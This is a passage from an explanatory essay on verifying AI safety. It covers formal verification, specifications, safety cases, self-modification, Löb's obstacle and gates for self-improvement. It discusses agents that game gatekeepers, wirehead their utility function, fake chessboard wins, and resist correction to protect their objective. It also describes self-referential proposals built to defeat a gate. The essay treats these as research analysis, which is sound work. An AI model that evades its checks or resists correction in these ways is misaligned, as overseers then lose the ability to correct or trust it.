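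- **Intervene during the run.** A monitor can block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, provided that someone has specified the operation.
- **Require a visible safeguard.** Evidence can confirm that a program backs up a user's files before its first deletion, because nothing it does later can change that fact.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes exact checking possible in principle. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, so checking them all can be infeasible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no verifier for highly capable systems can be infallible, complete (approving every safe system) and fast enough to use. Gumbau Mezquita regards this as a fundamental conflict between safety and generality, but a developer who needs only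 one safe system can manage without completeness. A gate that vets a system's changes to itself can also give up completeness, by rejecting some safe changes.

Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare among random programs. Cautious methods that never gave a wrong answer settled the safety of 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs. In a separate sample of 2.2 million programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none at any length.

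That is less reassuring for a powerful optimisation process, because it doesn't choose programs at random. If a system earns reward whenever the gatekeeper approves its work, training may favour the rare programs that the gatekeeper misjudges. When Pérez-Acle wrote a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full permitted time judged it correctly.

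### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that extend beyond programs to their effects. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. For the robot with the box, they might look like this:

- The world model predicts what each of the robot's movements would do to the objects and people in the room.
- The specification sets a limit on harm, such as a chance of less than one in a million of breaking anything valuable.
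- The verifier checks the robot's plan against the other two and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so the model can instead list many things a person might do and require the plan to be safe in every case. It can also allow for its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

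(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance (ε) of causing a side effect, the chance of avoiding side effects altogether is about 99.9% over 1,000 steps, 90% over 100,000 and 37% over a million. A guarantee that is excellent for moving a box may therefore be of little use for running an electricity grid for years.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification that relies on any easily measured stand-in for harm is subject to Goodhart's law. They also want the system to be able to satisfy the specification completely, which would "relieve optimisation pressure". But as with the capped proxy for the three goods, a system that did so would leave alone only what the specification protects.

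The critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers the task of proving that a strand of DNA is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can affect it for years. One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. That is far more plausible, but it would give no protection against any other pathogen.

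*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible.

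That last argument is stronger for deliberate takeovers than for side effects. A system needs an accurate model to carry out a complicated plan, but it can do great damage through something its model leaves out.

### The British programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British government programme. *Safeguarded AI*, a page by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives its budget as £59 million. The programme's original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. It also set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to do the necessary work.

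In November 2025 the agency cancelled the specialised training. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then running the programme, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the required skills soon anyway. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a more modest goal. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on verification tools and will apply them to cybersecurity first.

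Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because much of what needs protecting is software. An earlier American project used formally verified software in a crewed helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Verifying firewalls would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence that anyone could verify an AI system's effects on a society or an ecosystem.

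### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Proofs about software used to require years of specialist work. AI systems can now write proofs of hard theorems in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system translated the compression program zlib into Lean and proved the translation correct for every possible input. In a later talk, de Moura describes how two mathematicians used ChatGPT to write a machine-checked solution to a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000.

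It doesn't matter whether anyone trusts the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checker will reject a mistake. But the checker can't tell whether the theorem expresses what people wanted. A natural requirement for a compression program is that no file should change when someone compresses it and then restores it:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x

A program that leaves the file unchanged also satisfies this equation. To exclude it, someone has to notice that the specification doesn't mention making files smaller.

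Experts also miss gaps in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

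AI can help people specify what they want. Lahiri describes a tool that shows programmers cases where several versions of a program give different results and asks which result they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. But Lahiri also points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. For side effects, the "user" includes people who may never have heard of the system, and they may disagree about what counts as harm. *AuXSpec* (2026) therefore treats specification as a barrier that becomes more important as AI gets better at writing code and proving it correct.

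Ammann similarly expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. One specification Ammann proposes would limit the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This uses the inaction baseline again, so a proof that a system meets the specification would be subject to that baseline's problems.

AI-written world models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested 135 game models that language models had written. All but one passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. An exact match is a strict standard, and some of the differences may have been harmless, but others would change a safety calculation. In open-ended situations, most of the models left out structure that the researchers expected. The missing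 structure could include a person with something at stake. A planner that calculated relative reachability from such a model would get the wrong answer even with perfect arithmetic.

### Safety cases and irreversible harm

People routinely use technology without a guarantee that it is safe. No one has proved that an aircraft will never crash, so regulators require strong evidence that crashes will be rare enough. Developers can present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On this view, demanding a proof from AI developers holds them to a standard that no other industry meets.

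Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, so the dispute is narrower than it seems. They want those cases to include numbers, which may come from tests, theory or both. A speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

Drug trials also show why ordinary standards may not be enough. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Regulators can tolerate this uncertainty partly because they can withdraw the drug if reports of harm appear. Bridge builders also learned from failures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But people could not correct their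 mistakes after an AI disaster that left no survivors or permanently ended human control.

Repeated small risks also add up. A one-in-1,000 chance of irreversible catastrophe each year becomes a 9.5% chance over a century. To show by testing alone that the chance was below one in a million per use, a developer would need about 3 million trials in a row without a failure, all in realistic conditions. A single failure during testing might be the catastrophe itself.

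The possibility of irreversible harm therefore justifies a much stronger safety case than a drug or a bridge needs, and that case can't rely mainly on trial and error. It need not be a formal proof, however. If there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something deadly, a flawless proof based on that model can't by itself justify more than 99% confidence that the agent is safe. Keeping backups and limiting what an agent can reach may reduce the danger more than another proof would, because they make mistakes easier to undo.

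## Whether a system can prove that its own changes are safe

A proof or a clean test record applies only to the system that someone checked. If that system later rewrites its own code or trains its replacement, the evidence does not cover the new version. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system could check its own changes, so that the original guarantee would hold for every later version.

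### Four kinds of self-modification

Self-modification covers changes of very different depth:

| Change | Example | Why an earlier guarantee may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts | A coding agent writes a script for deleting old files and adds it to its standing instructions | The guarantee covered only the actions available at the time |
| Weights | A model trains on records of its own work | Its policy may change even in situations that the training didn't involve |
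| Objective | A robot removes the penalty for breakages from its reward function | Any assurance about its aims describes the old objective |
| Successor | An agent trains a new system and hands over its work | The new system may have nothing in common with the old one |

Ordinary learning doesn't have to count as self-modification, which begins when a system can replace the rule it uses to choose actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls this rule a policy and defines it as giving an action for every possible history. A program with a fixed method of learning from experience keeps the same policy however much its behaviour changes, so a guarantee that covered every history would cover the learning too.

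A system can also modify itself by accident or indirectly. A Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, or a robot might plug itself into a terminal and patch its code. A system could also influence the people who maintain it. Denying a system permission to edit its files blocks only one route to self-modification.

Suppose an inspector proves that version 1 of a robot breaks nothing. The inspector also needs to know that version 1 won't build a careless version 2, and that version 2 won't build a careless version 3. The property therefore has to refer to itself:

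a safe system causes no harmful side effects and builds only safe successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property "tiles" when an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. If version 1 has such a property, so does every later version, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. Demski et al. doubt that a safety property can usually tile by itself. For example, if the argument for the property depends on how the agent makes decisions, that way of making decisions has to persist too.

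Because of Rice's theorem, no system can judge every possible successor correctly, so a cautious one will have to reject some that are safe.

### Gandhi and the pill

There is a simple reason to hope that systems will keep good objectives without being forced to. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and doesn't want people to die, so he will very likely refuse it. The argument for AI has the same form:

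1. The system judges a proposed change by its present objective.
2. It correctly predicts how the change would affect its later behaviour.
3. If it came to seek a certain outcome, that outcome would become more likely.
4. A system that dislikes the outcome will therefore refuse a change that would make it seek the outcome.

Omohundro reached a similar conclusion and listed goal preservation among the basic drives of advanced AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues infer that designers should look for a system that prefers to be safe, rather than rely on a separate "conscience module" to restrain one with other preferences. A system has reason to protect its own objective, but it may have equally good reason to remove a restraint that lowers its score.

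The argument depends most on its second premise. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but nobody can determine the effects of retraining a large model by reading its new weights. Gandhi might well take a different pill that improves memory if nobody knew that it also weakens compassion. Similarly, a system that modifies itself for a good reason may overlook the side effects of the change.

By the same argument, a system that preserves its objective also preserves whatever the objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no reason to refuse a change to itself that saves another second but makes it break more vases. Gandhi's refusal to take the pill protects other people because he already cared about them.

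### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues expressed the argument mathematically. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function (an objective written as numbers) it will use next. The agent can make any modification at any time and knows which modification each action makes.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now but would win only 5% after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to play well. These figures are invented, but they show how three kinds of agent would evaluate the command:

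| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value per game if it keeps its objective | Value per game if it types the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | 0.60 | 0.05 |

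Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always satisfied is an optimal choice in every situation. They warn that the agent might then act only to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make the agent hard to stop.

An ignorant agent doesn't consider that a modification will change its behaviour. It is indifferent between keeping its objective and typing the command, so it may damage itself by accident.

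Only the realistic agent reasons as Gandhi does. The main theorem is that if this agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, the paper considers an agent that installs a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that policy has a lower expected value than taking the same action with the original policy, and an optimal agent would not do it.

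This confirms the Gandhi argument for a perfect reasoner that values the future in the right way. It doesn't show that self-modification is safe in general, because the theorem measures harm only by the original utility function. The theorem also doesn't cover interference with the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of getting reward, but it might reprogram the chessboard to record wins that never happened.

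A realistic agent will also resist correction, because it tends to protect its objective whether that objective is good or bad. In the three-goods example, a robot at (4, 4, 4) has a proxy score of 2.77 and can raise it to almost 3.58 by using up the third good. If someone offers to add that good to its objective, the robot can work out that accepting would leave it about 0.81 worse off by its current objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy requires a robot that permits such changes. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want will prefer to stop learning if the learning is set up badly.

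### Small mistakes that grow

No real system is a perfect reasoner. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined how slight imperfections in an agent affect the theorem. The effect depends on whether the imperfection is in the agent's choices or its knowledge.

Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and counts each later step for γ times as much as the one before. Suppose its choices are imperfect, so that its first action may be worth up to ε less than the best available one. After k steps in which it could modify itself, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

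the smaller of ε ÷ γᵏ and 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

The second quantity is the most that any agent could earn. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that maximum is 100, and the worst case develops as follows:

| Steps taken | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 31 |
| 917 or more | 100 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, a disaster 917 steps away counts for only a ten-thousandth of its eventual size. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 may therefore install a policy that behaves well until then and terribly afterwards. If it couldn't modify itself, it would choose again at that point, and its choice would again be within 0.01 of the best. The modified agent no longer has the policy that would have made that choice. Agents that discount the future more heavily can deteriorate faster. With γ = 0.9, the same initial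 error allows a total loss after 66 steps.

Imperfect knowledge has a much milder effect. Suppose the agent always takes the action its beliefs favour, but the probabilities it gives to its next observation are wrong by up to 0.0001. With γ = 0.99, it loses at most about 2 of the possible 100, however long it runs. An error of up to 0.01 in its utility function has the same maximum loss. Such an agent keeps acting on its slightly mistaken view of the world, and sees no benefit in changes that would make it worse according to that view.

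The result about imperfect prediction covers only beliefs about the outside world, so it weakens the second premise of the Gandhi argument less than it first appears to. The agent in this model always knows which policy a modification will install. A system that misjudged what retraining would do to its own weights would be making something more like an error of choice, and those errors can grow. The limit for a mistaken utility function also holds only if the error is small in every possible history, which excludes a function that leaves out something valuable.

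Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that most agents would decline this way. Their model has no people who could notice the decline and intervene. The result does not matter to anyone who actually cares less about the future at the agent's discount rate, because the loss as valued at the start never exceeds ε. It does matter if designers introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable, which is the more likely reason.

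### Löb's theorem

A cautious designer might require the system to prove that its new version is trustworthy before adopting any change. A theorem in logic is an obstacle to this for a system that reasons entirely by formal proof.

Let S be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems. Assume that S is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. In 1955 Martin Löb proved, in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin, that for any statement A:

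if S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A

S can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can prove the statement anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then A". Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic.
3. If S proves L, then S also proves "S proves L", because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting this together with L gives a proof of A.
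4. Step 3 uses only reasoning available within S, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
5. Combining this with step 1, S proves "if S proves L, then A". But that sentence is L, so S has proved L.
6. By step 3, S proves A.

Suppose a robot reasons in S and moves only after proving that the move is harmless. It plans to build a faster successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule.

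1. The successor will make a move only if it finds a proof in S that the move is harmless.
2. The first robot can't check all those moves in advance. A faster successor is useful largely because it will find moves that the first robot hasn't considered.
3. The first robot therefore needs a general assurance that, for every move, if S proves the move harmless, then it is harmless.
4. This assurance applies to knocking over the vase. It implies that if S proves knocking over the vase harmless, then knocking over the vase is harmless.
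5. By Löb's theorem, S can prove that sentence only if S also proves that knocking over the vase is harmless.
6. If everything S proves is true, the robot can't prove the assurance, so it rejects the successor.

The robot can't rule out a broken vase by assuming that S never proves a falsehood, because that is what it is trying to prove. It would reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle. A person watching the robot can see that the successor is as reliable as the original, but only by assuming something about S that S can't prove.

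### Ways round the obstacle

One answer is to let the second system reason but not act. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers an assistant that searches for proofs on behalf of the first agent. The agent still can't infer that a move is harmless from learning that the assistant has proved it harmless. It can check the proof line by line, or its designers can add a rule that permits any move the formal system S proves harmless, in which case they are trusting S on the agent's behalf.

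The extra rule leaves gaps. Suppose the agent proves that at least one of two statements is true, either that a move is harmless or that S proves it harmless. Proving either statement on its own would permit the move, but the agent doesn't know which one is true, so it has no permission. The arrangement also gives up the successor's ability to act independently, which was what made a successor attractive.

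#### A countdown of trust

A successor can act independently if it uses a weaker logic. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ add the principle that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent using S₅ can approve a successor that uses S₄. After five replacements, the agent uses S₀ and can't approve another agent of the same kind.

This limitation is less serious than it first appears. A designer who expects a million changes can start at level one million, and even the last version can still do ordinary arithmetic. But the designer has to set the maximum number of changes in advance, and no version can approve a successor with a logic as strong as its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain of successors forever without letting the agents' reasoning power fall below a chosen level. Weaver calls these constructions clever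 but nonstandard.

Weaver's own proposal uses the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one for which a perfect justification exists. The system may infer that a true statement is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. This restriction lets the system prove that all its theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. If designers let an agent act on assertible statements as well as proved ones, it can use its assistant's results, which closes the gap in the either-or case.

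Successors that act need a further device. The first agent must prove that its action makes success assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". The second agent's number is κ₂, the third's is κ₃, and each number is one higher than the next:

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever

Each agent can approve its successor because its own standard is one level looser. The levels again count down, but they never reach zero. Ordinary whole numbers can't do this, so the κs have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

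The drawback is that the first agent never proves that its successor will achieve the goal, only that success is assertible to some indefinite degree. An outside observer has some reassurance, because Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the basic version of the system will never prove a false arithmetical statement assertible. Whether the agent's designers should build a more powerful machine on that basis is a separate judgement.

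#### Giving up self-knowledge

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes a different assumption. Löb's proof requires that when S proves something, it also proves that it has done so. The equivalent for beliefs, called positive introspection, is that anyone who believes a statement also believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory if they include this principle and can express self-referential sentences.

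The replacement logics drop positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. In one of them, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. Such an agent can consistently hold that everything it knows is true.

That is a reasonable description of people, who often can't tell whether they know something, but it is less useful for the robot, whose beliefs are theorems of S. Any computer can check whether a list of symbols is a valid proof, so the robot can't choose to lack this form of self-knowledge. Ahrenbach also models an agent's view of its own beliefs, not its decision to build a successor, and connecting the two would take further work.

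### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a self-modifying system based on proof, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its environment and its utility function. While one part of the program interacts with the world, another searches systematically for a proof of a statement of this form:

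expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine switches to a rewrite of itself when it finds a proof that switching now has a higher value than waiting. The value of waiting includes that of any better rewrite the machine might find later, so Schmidhuber could prove that each switch is optimal in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative.

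The result assumes that designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. The promised benefit will appear in the real world only if the axioms are also true of the machine and its surroundings. If they omit a relevant hazard, a rewrite with a valid proof can still cause a disaster.

Requiring proof also excludes many good changes. A rewrite that would almost certainly help may have no proof, or none short enough to find. The machine should be able to prove that a new program does a fixed calculation faster. A new version of its proof searcher is harder to assess, because its value depends on whether the theorems it will find are true, and the Löbian obstacle prevents the machine from proving this in general.

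In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Gödel machine as a theoretical toy system, to be extended step by step to less idealised conditions. It is still more useful for stating what provable self-improvement would require than for building AI.

### Evidence instead of proof

One objection to this logic is that AI developers adopt a new version because it did well in tests, without proving that it is safe. A system that improved itself would probably do the same, in which case the lack of a proof wouldn't stop it from making changes.

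The objection has some mathematical support. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that reasons with probabilities may therefore be able to have high, though not complete, confidence in a successor that reasons the same way.

Armstrong didn't provide a guarantee, and the absence of an obstacle doesn't amount to one. Demski and colleagues sketch some first results for expected utility maximisers that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The simplest version chooses its entire policy at once and never strictly prefers to modify itself. But we can learn little from this about whether an agent can trust its later decisions, because this version has no later decisions to make.

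A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. It could then gain from a modification that forced it to press green.

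The proof for this version has to assume that such traps don't arise. It also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent can judge the value of its best future action before knowing what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this last ability to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and expect even the next improvements to be "woefully unrealistic".

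Whether it uses proof or probability, an agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee, so it must rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent also can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

Evidence also has to be extremely strong if a system changes often. Suppose a system makes a million successive changes, as Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind, and each has the same independent chance of being catastrophic. For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the risk from each change must be no more than about one in 100 million. Establishing a rate that low from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take a record of about 300 million changes without a catastrophe. With only ten changes, a risk of one in 1,000 from each would be low enough.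 The objection is therefore much stronger for a system that people retrain a few times a year than for one that rewrites itself continually.

Proof and evidence are also less separate than the objection suggests. The Gödel machine's proofs rest on axioms about the world, which only evidence can support. A system that relies mainly on tests can still prove narrow claims about its code, such as that a faster version of a program gives the same outputs as the old one.

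Designers can also avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping one part of the system fixed. Weaver mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. If people verify a small proof checker and the system can't alter it, the system never has to prove that the checker's logic is sound. It can replace its other parts whenever the checker accepts a proof that the new part meets the specification. But the system can't improve the checker, and the checker won't catch side effects that the specification leaves out.

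## Whether outside checks can keep repeated changes safe

A gate is a procedure that decides whether to accept a proposed change to a system. It can be a set of automatic tests, a second AI model that reviews code, or a person. A gate outside the system avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system no longer has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But every practical gate makes mistakes, and frequent changes to the system create many chances for them.

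### How small risks add up

If each of n changes has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of changes | Risk of 1 in a million each | Risk of 1 in 100 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 3% |

Yudkowsky and colleagues give no calculation for their figure of a million changes. They note that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a system might make far fewer.

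The formula assumes that the risk from each change is independent. If the risks share a cause, the total can be much lower. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gate has a blind spot, which would let through one catastrophic change in every 10,000 changes, and that otherwise it lets through none. The average risk per change is again one in a million, but the risk over a million changes is only about 1%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the blind spot exists.

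Links between changes can also raise the risk, since each version helps to produce the next. Suppose the risk of disaster per change starts at one in 100 million and doubles every 100,000 changes, as the system becomes less like the programs the gate was designed for. The chance of disaster over a million changes is then 77%, compared with 1% if the risk per change stayed constant.

Undoing mistakes can greatly reduce the risk. If a later check catches 99% of dangerous changes before they do harm, and engineers restore the previous version each time, a risk of one in a million becomes one in 100 million. This works only if the new version can't prevent its own removal and the fault appears before the damage does, since restoring old code doesn't bring back a customer's deleted files.

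### A change that no automatic gate can judge correctly

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automatic gate cannot avoid all mistakes if it must always reach a verdict and handle every possible program. Such a gate cannot be both reliable, meaning it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, and complete, meaning it never rejects a change that does.

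Suppose the current robot always breaks the vase, and any version that spares the vase is an improvement. Someone proposes a new version that contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current robot with itself.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it breaks the vase.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it walks round the vase.

If the gate accepts this version, the vase breaks, so the gate isn't reliable. If the gate rejects this version, it has rejected a robot that would have spared the vase, so it isn't complete.

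The first step requires a program that can refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that such programs exist. The argument also assumes that the gate always finishes. Otherwise, the robot might never get past the first step.

Moser and colleagues use programs that print 0 or 1, but their argument applies to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can be higher for one program than another. They acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit example of a change that defeats the gate. It also suggests that a similar failure could arise in practice if a system can predict the gate's verdicts and design its proposals around them.

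Giving the gate an easier task doesn't help. Suppose it only has to pick one real improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. The first proposal can be a robot that breaks the vase if the gate picks it and spares the vase otherwise, while all the others are copies of the current robot. If the gate picks the first proposal, that robot breaks the vase. If it picks a copy, which changes nothing, or picks none, the first proposal would have spared the vase, so the gate has missed a real improvement.

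The theorem rules out only a gate that is both perfectly reliable and complete. A gate can be perfectly reliable by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. Requiring a proof, as in the Gödel machine, is a more useful way to be reliable, although Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Developers who used one would still need a definition of "improvement" that took harmful side effects into account.

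### Random, hidden and human gates

A gate could toss coins to make its verdict unpredictable. Moser and colleagues consider one that always finishes and has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong about any proposal. A computer could calculate this gate's exact chance of accepting a proposal by working through every possible sequence of tosses, then accept whenever that chance was at least half. That would be a reliable and complete gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out, so the coin-tossing gate is impossible too.

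Keeping the gate's code secret gives some practical protection, because a proposer can't easily build the contradictory robot without it. But that robot is still a possible program, so the gate can't be right about every proposal. The protection also weakens if the proposer learns from past verdicts or reads the reviewer's comments. A gate that changes its behaviour over time has the same weakness, since some proposal defeats it in each state it can reach.

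The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop, but it doesn't show that people judge changes well. People are also slow, and reviewing a million changes at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A person could instead review a sample, or only the changes that are hard to undo.

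### What a time limit restores

Because real tests have limits, suppose the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, limits the time for producing each one, runs each for at most T steps, and accepts the first that scores higher than the current version. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes. It never accepts a proposal that fails to raise the measured score, and it finds one that raises the score whenever the proposals it can examine include one.

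The contradictory robot causes no trouble here because it runs out of time and scores zero. It has to run the whole gate first, and the gate takes more than T steps because it spends up to T steps on each robot it tests.

This guarantee covers only the measured score, and the true score can move in the opposite direction. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates. In a six-task version, the true score counts every task the system eventually solves, while the measured score counts only those it solves within the time limit. The original system solves all six tasks, but each slightly after the time limit.

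| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates affects two tasks that the system used to solve slowly. After the update, the system solves one of them quickly and fails the other. A gate that is always right about the measured score accepts all three updates, and the system ends up solving half as many tasks as before.

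The loss goes unnoticed because late and wrong answers both score zero. This can happen without an adversary or a program that refers to its own code. If users had no use for late answers, nothing of value would be lost, so the example depends on the time limit being a proxy for what people want.

Harmful side effects could build up in the same way. A coding agent might finish more tasks in time by skipping backups, and the test would end long before anyone needed a backup.

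A longer test exposes the loss in the table, because with enough time the original scores 6 and the last version scores 3. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short time limit for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. Developers need to keep the original version, or at least its score on the long test, because a score of 3 alone doesn't show that the system used to do better.

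The longer test can also miss harms that take decades to appear, as the loss of Guam's birds did. Nobody yet knows how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted its proposals to the schedule of long tests.

### Limits on what a system can become

Repeated testing can also fail because a system that keeps choosing changes that do well on the same data may end up fitting the data instead of learning the task. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when a self-modifying system can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

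Whether outside checks can keep repeated changes safe depends on capacity, which measures how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. One standard definition is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a system sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Polynomials of degree 9 have a capacity of 10, so one of them can fit any labelling of ten different numbers, even a random one. A perfect score on ten examples would therefore be no evidence that the system could classify an eleventh.

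Wang and colleagues prove that a system that changes itself can learn reliably, whatever the source of its examples, if and only if the combined capacity of all the versions it could become is limited. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because even if every version contains a single fixed rule, and so has zero capacity, an endless variety of them could fit anything.

They also propose a gate with two conditions. The new version must belong to a family of rules, chosen in advance, with a capacity of at most K. It must also beat the old version by a sufficient margin on separate test data:

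new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

n is the number of test examples, δ is the accepted chance that the test data are misleading, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The second formula leaves out a constant factor. The margin includes ε twice because the old version's error may look too high by ε while the new version's looks too low by ε.

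Every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, unless the test data happen to be misleading. The chance of misleading data doesn't grow with the number of changes, because the bound covers every rule in the family at once. In the earlier calculation, each change added another chance of disaster.

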